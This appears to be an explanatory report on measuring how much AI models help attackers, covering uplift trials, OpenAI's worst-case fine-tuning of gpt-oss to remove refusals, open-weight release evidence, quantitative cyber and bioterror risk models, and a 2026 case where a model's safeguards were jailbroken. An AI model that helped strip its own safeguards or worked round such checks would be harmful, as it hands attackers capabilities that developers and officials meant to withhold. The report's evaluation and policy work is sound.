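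Models may also change during a trial. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such trials, and rapidly changing models were among the difficulties they described. Participants in Active Site's eight-week trial received GPT-5 after about six weeks, so the trial measured a mixture of older and newer models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using one version throughout, which makes the result easier to interpret but means that it describes an older model by the time it is published.

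### How many people a trial needs

The number of people needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the part in square brackets is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so

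n = 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025 ≈ 430

| Success rate in one group | Success rate in the other | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | About 70 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 10% | 12% | About 3,800 |
| 10% | 11% | About 14,700 |

Active Site's trial was only big enough for the first row. The third row matches M's two points in the hospital example, so measuring the marginal uplift of one model over a similar one could take more than 7,000 people. The leak described earlier, which shrinks a five-point gap to four, raises the number in the second row from 430 to about 720. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard of proof for new claims, with an acceptable false alarm risk of 0.5%, which on its own would raise the 430 to about 730.

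METR (2026) puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, on top of more than a year's work by a team of four. A trial with 860 people would cost less than the nearly $11 million this rate implies, because most of the costs are fixed. METR adds that giving another model to participants already recruited is straightforward. This is true if everyone uses all the models, but comparing the models requires a separate, large group for each.

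Researchers need fewer people if they score the work in more detail. Suppose the number of critical failures typically varies by about two from one protocol to another. Twelve people per group would then be enough to detect a difference of 2.3 failures between groups, and 63 would be enough to detect a difference of one. Trials of written plans can therefore work with small groups, but pass-or-fail laboratory trials can't. But a protocol with fewer critical failures is still useless if one remains, which limits what the more detailed score can show.

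### What a null result can rule out

Active Site's trial did not find a difference in its main result, but it could not rule out a large one. The result is compatible with anything from models reducing the chance of success to about a quarter of what it was without them, to models raising it 2.6-fold, from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

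The trial does count strongly against the gap of 15 percentage points that forecasters had expected. It also limits how large marginal uplift could be, even though it didn't compare one model with another. If having more models doesn't make people perform worse, no single model can add more than all of them together, so a small total means each model's marginal uplift is small. A large total would not show how much each model adds, because the models may all supply the same help.

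To use a null result as reassurance, researchers should decide beforehand on the largest effect they could tolerate, then check that the whole range of plausible effects lies below it. If officials could accept a model that made novices up to 1.5 times as likely to succeed, this trial would not have shown that the model it tested was within that limit.

The result also applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real novice would have to arrange, but barred them from studying at home, which a real novice would do. They had four hours of training in how to use AI. The models date from mid-2025, when the leading one scored 43.8% on a difficult virology test where human virologists averaged 22%. Mythos Preview scored 57% on it in April 2026. That makes more uplift plausible, but the laboratory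 trial gives reason to be cautious about inferring uplift from such scores.

METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial. It proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can run on every model between trials. If a trial shows more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can then tighten its safeguards. METR accepts that this plan does not work for releases that cannot be reversed.

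## Testing a model before its weights are published

METR's exception for irreversible releases covers every open-weight model. As Khawam points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), developers lose control once they publish the weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can also train away its safeguards. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found this surprisingly easy.

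An assessor needs to estimate how much somebody could get out of an open model after removing its safeguards, and perhaps after training it further in a harmful skill. Testing the model with its safeguards on reveals little about this. The estimate also has to hold for years, as people invent new scaffolds and training methods. The baseline for comparison is the best model that anyone can already download.

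A mistake does more harm when nobody can correct it, though the extra harm may be limited. In the earlier calculation, M added 0.3 successful attacks on hospitals a month. If M is closed and its developer notices and fixes the problem after a month, the total is 0.3. With open weights, the extra attacks continue until another open model catches up and M no longer adds anything. If that takes four months, the total is 1.2. This assumes that the other model would have arrived then anyway, but rival developers can build on published weights, so releasing M may bring it forward. Wrongly holding the weights back is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish them later.

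### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, to find out what a determined attacker might achieve.

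Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They trained the larger of the two gpt-oss versions using OpenAI's own best methods, and tested it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but Wallace and colleagues considered gpt-oss too far from a dangerous level of this ability for extra training to make much difference.

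The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and it kept its general ability. They then gave it practice in each field. Web browsing was an important part of the biology training.

Three open-weight comparison models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, represented what attackers could already download. OpenAI's closed model o3 served as a fixed reference level of danger, which OpenAI had judged to be below the High threshold in its safety policy. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful counterfactual help to create known threats. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

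| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
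| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the other open models in troubleshooting, which was tested with questions experts had written about laboratory procedures they had used themselves. Of the tests in the table, this is probably the closest to the problems that Active Site's novices couldn't solve, so a lead here could matter more than the same lead on a test of knowledge. But the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model. When they compared the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing to the other open models, at least one of the others matched or nearly matched its score on most tests.

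The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. gpt-oss's scores on professional-level hacking exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. That is good evidence that none of them could carry out a long attack alone in 2025, but it doesn't show which was more capable, because they all failed. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach.

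An attacker can also try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. Somebody searching downloaded code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but so many attempts on a live network would probably expose the attacker.

The gpt-oss study concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing what open models could do, and that the marginal risk was small. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The evidence is weaker for cybersecurity, where the study compared gpt-oss only with o3 and so did not measure how much hacking ability it added beyond that of other open models.

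### The comparison today

If OpenAI first published gpt-oss now, it would add almost nothing for a hacker who can run the leading open models. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performs about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Mistral, a French developer, reports that its open-weight Large 4 solves 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Wallace and colleagues used a version of Cybench to decide when to stop training gpt-oss.

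The finding that gpt-oss was below High does not apply to these newer models. Part of the case for publishing gpt-oss was that even a maliciously trained version could do only limited damage. Nobody can assume that about an open model that hacks as well as Mythos 5. The newer hacking results don't cover biology, the area where gpt-oss came closest in 2025 to adding to what hostile actors could already do.

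### What developers reported with the releases of late 2026

Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta writes that it gave the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. The announcement doesn't compare the model's risks with those of other open models. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". If outsiders find a mistake in that report, Meta won't be able to withdraw the model. Meta still controls Muse Wonder, a more advanced model that it is keeping proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

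Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service on 6 October, before publishing the weights. It said that security companies, other vetted partners and state authorities would test a version with fewer restrictions before the weights came out. During such a preview, the developer can still decide not to release the weights. But *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the published version had three more weeks of training, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Tests of the first preview would therefore have underestimated the abilities of the model published on 29 October.

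When Mistral released the weights of Large 4, it wrote that it was "advancing the frontier of open models in agentic coding and cybersecurity". That claim makes it harder to argue that the release added little, but *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls the model "mid-pack", and Mistral's own chart fits that description better. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, while two Chinese open models scored 56% and 57%.

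The chart would still be a poor substitute for a worst-case test. GLM-5.3 scored only 36% on the index, while the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash scored 50%, even though GLM-5.3 did well on other hacking tests. Refusals may explain some of this, since Mistral says several leading closed models score near zero on one of the index's tests because they refuse it. An attacker could train an open model to stop refusing, so a score that counts refusals as failures can understate the model's abilities.

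Mistral also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Those refusals could deter a casual user, but an assessor can't learn much from them about a skilled user, who could do what Wallace and colleagues did to gpt-oss. GLM-5.3 refused 87% on the same measure, yet Anthropic got past its safeguards most of the time with simple techniques.

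Amazon published its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compares it with seven other open models and five closed ones on coding, science and office work, but the benchmark table includes no dedicated test of hacking or biological weapons. Amazon has published such tests before. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) evaluated its Nova 2.0 Lite for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for offensive cyber operations. In its safety framework, Amazon promises not to deploy models above specified risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. This promise is hard to keep if an open-weight model exceeds a threshold, because users can remove the safeguards.

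Amazon would have needed to compare Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro in hacking and biology to support an argument that releasing Ergo's weights would add little to what hostile actors could already do. Kimi's weights had been available for almost a month, and KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Kimi scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 38 for Ergo. Those scores would have made the argument easy to make, but the index measures general ability rather than ability in those two fields.

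For the leading Chinese models, much of the evidence comes from outsiders who tested them after release. Anthropic, for example, published its warning about GLM-5.3 in late September, a month after the weights came out. Such tests can help defenders prepare and inform decisions about the next model, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### When an equal open model already exists

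The case for publishing is simplest when another open model can already do everything the new one can. The new model's marginal uplift is then zero, so withholding it would deprive legitimate users of another choice without making attackers less capable.

One reply is that small additions to risk accumulate from one release to the next. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk, which their comparison with o3 allowed them to do.

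A fixed level works well until another developer publishes a model above it. A company with an open-weight model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro might then fail the absolute test but pass the marginal one. The argument that small increases accumulate is weaker here, since an exactly equal model adds no increase. A company could promise to publish only models that are no better than the best open one, but it would have trouble checking that a model met this condition. Some of the tests on gpt-oss had margins of error several points wide, enough to hide a series of small improvements.

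Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that models with equal scores can still differ in ways that matter to an attacker. One may be easier to run or train further, or may invent fewer facts, which matters to a novice who can't recognise a wrong answer. For example, in Amazon's tests, Muse Spark Open solved 56.6% of the tasks on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so judged by score alone it adds nothing to what Kimi already offers. But Meta says Muse Spark Open is the first model in its class to run on two desktop Macs, so an attacker who wants to avoid rented servers might be able to use it but not Kimi.

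An assessor can answer this by including hardware and money in the description of each actor, and comparing the best systems that actor could run. The difference will be large for some attackers and negligible for others. A state, for example, can run either model. Ergo's cost advantage over Kimi K3.1 Pro is also small. Amazon reports that Ergo costs an average of $1.41 per software task, compared with $1.58 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

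The most difficult objection is that testers may underestimate what others will get out of a model. Wallace and colleagues listed reasons why they might have done so, including limited training data, simple scaffolds and the possibility that others could add back knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Later experience supports their caution. Further training by Z.ai roughly doubled its model's ExploitBench score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and three extra weeks of training by Mistral raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, from 28% to 41%. Both companies had far more experience of training models than most attackers, but their results show that gpt-oss's small gains in hacking are no guide to how much other models can improve.

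Better training would also improve the alternatives, however. If it would raise the scores of both gpt-oss and Kimi K2 by ten points, a tester who didn't find it would underestimate the danger of each model but not the difference between them. Underestimation is therefore a more serious problem for a claim that a model is safe than for a claim that it adds little. The claim that it adds little fails if the new model has more room to improve than the alternatives, which a tester can check only by training both.

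Advocates of open release also point to its benefits. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82% on a test that asks a model to reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, which leading closed models refused to do. It also warns that a defender who loses access to a closed model during an attack faces a serious security risk. Hugging Face had already turned to an open model when closed ones blocked its requests. Researchers can also retrain an open model and run their own worst-case tests. *Media Monitor* reports that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models.

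These benefits, like the risks, should be measured against what existing open models already provide, because defenders can download those models too. But defenders may be less willing than attackers to use them. A hospital or government office may have rules against running a Chinese model, while a criminal group can use whichever model works best. A European or American model equal to Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore help some defenders considerably and give attackers almost nothing. If the new model is clearly better than every open alternative, attackers gain as well, and the developer can't reverse their gain after publishing the weights.

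## From a capability difference to an estimate of risk

ExploitBench showed that Mythos Preview was far better than GPT-5.5 at writing browser exploits. An official deciding whether to restrict Mythos Preview would want to know how many more companies criminals would break into with it, and how much the victims would lose. The benchmark alone can't be used to estimate this, because it doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, whether they had been limited by their ability to write browser exploits, or what each victim would lose.

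In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to the final theft or damage, and look for the stages where AI would save attackers the most time, money or expertise. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of their 50 unpublished exercises. They concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected other stages, such as scouting and avoiding detection.

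### Four factors and nine scenarios

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go as far as an amount of money. For each kind of attack, they estimate

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

They first estimate the four factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using industry and police data, past cases and expert review. They then repeat the estimates for attackers with unrestricted access to AI of a given ability.

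The researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps. They use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. They keep the tactics whose failure would end the attack and multiply their chances of success, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describes the method in full.

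Two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, represent the AI's ability. BountyBench is a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. An expert looks at a benchmark task and estimates, for example, an attacker's chance of getting into a network using an AI model that can solve this task and all the easier ones. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. Software then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, so the uncertainty about each factor carries through to the final estimate.

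Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, ransomware against a small company, in which criminals lock the company's data and demand payment. The experts made estimates, discussed them and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

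The results compare the best AI of October 2025 with no AI. Attackers range from hobbyists (level 1) to the most capable states (level 5).

| Attacker level | Attack | Estimated annual harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher, with the largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing access to networks and selling it | Higher |
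| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

No single one of the four factors explains the increases in every scenario, though attempts per attacker was never the main one. In the data theft scenario, harm grew because there were more attacks, while the chance of success didn't improve, so an assessor who looked only at the chance of success would have missed the increase.

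The two decreases are probably not evidence that AI protects anyone. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the original ones, and that alone can lower an average. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

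Suppose the lowest plausible damage is close to zero, the best guess is $1 million and the highest is $20 million. The average is $4 million. If a second expert has the same best guess but puts the highest value at $8 million, the average falls to $2 million.

The simulated experts also tended to give lower estimates than the human experts. In the one scenario that both groups covered, their probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large. The other eight scenarios could therefore understate the risk, although the humans were not always careful. One estimated a third as many attackers with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting value.

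Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers, which they describe as illustrative, for decisions. The numbers are also out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which set the Cybench level for "current" AI, solved 55% of the tasks, and Mistral now reports that a model anyone can download solves 93%. If the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since October 2025, it would have grown about eightfold by December 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already well ahead of that trend. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, and found it significantly higher than that from the AI of October 2025.

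### The same sum against a rival

The hospital example shows how the four factors combine. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year without AI, and each success costs a hospital $2 million. An AI model saves work, so each group makes six attempts a year, and a few more groups join in. Each attempt's chance of success stays the same.

| What the groups can use (illustrative figures) | Groups | Attempts per group | Chance of success | Annual harm |
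|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and ordinary tools | 20 | 5 | 4% | $8 million |
| Search, ordinary tools and M | 25 | 6 | 11% | $33 million |
| Search, ordinary tools and O | 24 | 6 | 10% | $28.8 million |
| All of these | 25 | 6 | 12% | $36 million |

Compared with no AI model, M adds $25 million a year. If the groups can already download O, M adds $7.2 million, less than a third as much. Extra groups and attempts contribute little to the second figure because O has already attracted nearly all of them.

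The results of Murray and colleagues correspond to the $25 million. They call the difference "marginal risk", but their baseline contains no useful AI, so it doesn't measure what one model adds to another. Their method could measure that if someone ran it once with each model's benchmark scores. The comparison would be coarse, because in the ransomware scenario the experts considered only five tasks from each benchmark, and two models that fell between the same pair of tasks would get the same risk estimate.

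The method also assumes that attackers can get past any safeguards. To compare a well-guarded closed model with an open one, an assessor would have to multiply the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets access. Murray and colleagues suggested this step but left it out because determined actors could still jailbreak even the leading models.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose an attack on a hospital has four steps, and the attacker's chances are 5% for getting in, 80% for taking over an administrator's account, 90% for spreading through the network and 95% for locking the records. The chance of completing all four is

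0.05 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 3.4%

An AI model that made the last step certain to succeed would raise the overall chance of success only to 3.6%, while one that raised the first step's chance from 5% to 50% would raise it to 34%. Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance, but a step that already succeeds 95% of the time can barely improve. To save their experts work, Murray and colleagues didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

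An AI model can help an attacker substantially and still look harmless if the attack has two hard steps. Suppose each hard step succeeds 1% of the time and everything else is certain, so the attacker succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A model that makes one of the hard steps certain raises the chance of success to 1%, an increase of less than one percentage point. If a later model does the same for the other step, it adds 99 points, although the two improvements are equally large. A small lead over a rival can therefore matter a great deal if the extra ability helps with the step that still stops the attacker. An average score across many tasks doesn't show whether it does.

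*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, applies this reasoning to worms, which are programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. It looks at worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, and identifies the main bottleneck as "elite exploits". These work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive remote control and need no action by the victim. A browser exploit of the kind ExploitBench tests would not qualify by itself, because the victim has to open a web page first.

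In a small pilot survey, GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if a quarter of moderately skilled attackers could develop elite exploits with AI. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey assumes that AI gives attackers this ability, so an assessor still has to find out whether a particular model does so, and whether a rival model already does.

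### From laboratory skill to deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given education, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could do so without being stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an epidemic follows, and the number of deaths.

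Righetti then supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11% and helps with planning. The estimated number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

The risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because Righetti assumes that some people are less likely to try than others. On his central figures, biologists with laboratory doctorates are the smallest group but account for about three-quarters of the risk without the AI. Most of the people the AI makes capable have less training, and he assumes that each is less likely to attempt an attack, even after allowing for AI to encourage some of them.

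That allowance matters because raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only the share who would try, to one in a million, leaves them below 33,000, and doing both takes them above 100,000. An uplift trial can measure the change in success rate but not the change in how many people would try, and nobody has good data on how many would attempt an attack if they thought it would work. The trial with 153 novices found no sign of a ten-point rise from mid-2025 AI, so Righetti's scenario describes a possible future model.

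Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the calculation and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's. They had already read his reasoning and estimates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be.

### What forecasters expect

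The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), was a larger survey that did not show respondents an answer first. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that chance would change if AI reached various levels of ability.

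| Condition | Experts' median annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If half of all non-experts could make influenza, that should be more alarming than a high score on a written test, yet the median forecast is slightly lower. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the forecasts can't support fine comparisons between levels of ability.

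The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase. They combine protection against jailbreaks, a requirement that frontier models stay closed, and a legal duty on companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. Capable open-weight models have since made the closed-model requirement much harder to achieve. DNA screening would work whichever AI model an attacker used, but CSIS reports that the US government still has not finished a screening framework update due in August 2025.

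Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the best virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that its experts should then have raised their forecasts from 0.3% to about 1.5%.

A later survey casts doubt on that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had passed the test, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because they used different panels and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Even so, people may overestimate how much a future advance would change their views.

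A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, at least a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing each other's forecasts and the result of the trial with 153 novices. Their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The range also narrowed, perhaps because people learned from the trial or because they moved toward the group's view.

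Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with newer AI models. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast of the risk would be 0.7%. So a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the forecast, presumably because an attacker would still face other obstacles.

A single year cannot show whether a forecast of 0.3% was right, but the trial's results can be compared with what the forecasters predicted. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed without AI and 40% with it, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Superforecasters came closest, but there were so few virologists that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Knowing the science well does not seem to be enough to predict how novices will perform.

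### Gains to defenders

Murray and colleagues left out defenders' responses because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster. That may be true at first, but the omission makes the estimate one-sided. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that attackers and defenders can both automate the search for flaws, and the danger grows if repairs can't keep pace with discoveries.

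In the hospital example, M raises annual harm from $28.8 million to $36 million when O is already available. If hospitals also use M to find and repair flaws, and this lowers the attackers' chance of success from 12% to 9.6%, harm returns to $28.8 million and M adds no net harm. Faster recovery that cut the damage per attack from $2 million to $1.6 million would have the same effect. Any greater improvement would make releasing M beneficial, at least for this kind of attack.

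Few published figures can be used directly in that sum. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 unknown flaws but produced only 11 repairs, according to CSIS, and a repair protects nobody until users install it. *Cyber Superstorms* raises a similar problem with counting the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox, because attackers leave many flaws unexploited. Treating all 271 as prevented attacks would greatly exaggerate the benefit. CSIS also reports that Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 events from the July break-in within hours, work that would normally have taken days. Faster reconstruction could reduce the damage from an attack, but estimating by how much would require a comparison of losses.

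Repairs that hospitals could have made with O don't count as a benefit of M. The total also doesn't show who gains. A large hospital with its own security team may end up safer while a small clinic that installs updates late becomes an easier target.

### Attackers who change methods

Most of these calculations cover one kind of attack, but a real attacker can choose among several. Suppose a group has time for only one attempt to break into a hospital's network, with a 10% chance of success using a stolen password and a 2% chance using a software exploit. If an AI model raises the exploit's chance to 12%, a risk model that covers only exploits would show a sixfold increase. The group's chance of getting in would rise only from 10% to 12%, because without the AI model it would have used the password.

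The same mistake can hide a danger. If hospitals make exploits harder, a risk model that covers only exploits will show a large benefit, even if the group goes back to using passwords to get in. Adding up separate scenarios can also count the same harm twice. For example, when criminals steal access and sell it, most of the damage comes when a buyer uses that access for ransomware, which a separate ransomware scenario may already count.

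Entirely new kinds of attack cause a different problem, because without AI their number is zero, and no multiple of zero describes what AI adds. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. An assessor has to estimate the number of such attacks with AI directly, with no past cases to go on.

### Rare, extreme losses

A thousand attacks that cost $1 million each and a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster both give an expected loss of $1 billion. Insurers and governments can plan for the attacks, but the disaster would overwhelm them if it happened. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few catastrophes may make up much of the expected damage, and that experts struggle to account for these when estimating an average. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately. GovAI's question about a worm causing $10 billion or more in damage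 is a simple way to do this.

A risk estimate can change severalfold depending on how it treats extreme events. Righetti compared several sources on how many people an epidemic kills, and most of their averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowered that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Such epidemics are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate from history.

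### Using the estimates in a decision

Some errors matter less when an assessor compares two AI models. If there are ten times as many criminal groups as the hospital example assumes, every figure in its table is ten times too low, but M still raises the harm by 25% over O. A ranking of models or attacks can therefore be correct even when the inputs they share are badly wrong. This supports Murray and colleagues' view that their results are more useful for setting priorities than for predicting losses.

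Deciding whether to restrict a model usually also requires estimating how much harm the restriction would prevent. Suppose restricting M would cost its legitimate users $20 million a year. The restriction would prevent at most $7.2 million of harm with the original number of groups, which wouldn't justify the cost, but it could prevent $72 million with ten times as many groups. Real estimates are often at least this uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without the new AI abilities and from 0.15% to 13% with them.

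An official can still run the calculation with high and low values for each input to see which inputs change the decision, and then look for better evidence on those. In the hospital case, the police might be able to count the criminal groups more accurately. For epidemics, Righetti considers the evidence weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and on whether the viruses they could make would spread. Further tests of AI models would do little to settle either question.

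## The Claude Fable 5 case of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted an AI model that the public had been using for three days, because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls it the first time the US government had used export controls to block access to a commercial AI model already in wide use. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do everything the researchers had shown. That was probably true, but officials also worried about what other capabilities the same bypass might expose, and Anthropic's comparison is much weaker evidence on that question.

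### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Users at release | The general public | Vetted partners in Project Glasswing |
| Safeguards | The strongest Anthropic had used | Fewer |
| Return after the shutdown | 1 July | From 26 June, for approved US organisations |

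Small AI systems called classifiers check for risky requests to Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 redirects certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

For the tasks these safeguards cover, Fable 5's uplift depends almost entirely on whether they hold. While they do, an attacker gets Opus 4.8's answer, which was available anyway, so Fable 5 adds nothing. If they fail completely, the attacker in effect has Mythos 5. Suppose the criminal group in the hospital example has a 12% chance of success with the models it can already get, and would have an 18% chance with Mythos 5. If q is the chance that the group gets past the safeguards, the marginal uplift of Fable 5 in percentage points is

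q × (18 − 12)

That is 0.3 points if q is 5%, and six points if q is 100%. The formula treats a bypass as all or nothing, but most real bypasses let some requests through and leave others blocked. The June dispute was largely about how much this one let through.

Nobody had reason to think q was zero. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release. They found weaknesses, but no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's documentation recorded that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous work within days. Anthropic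 also expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually.

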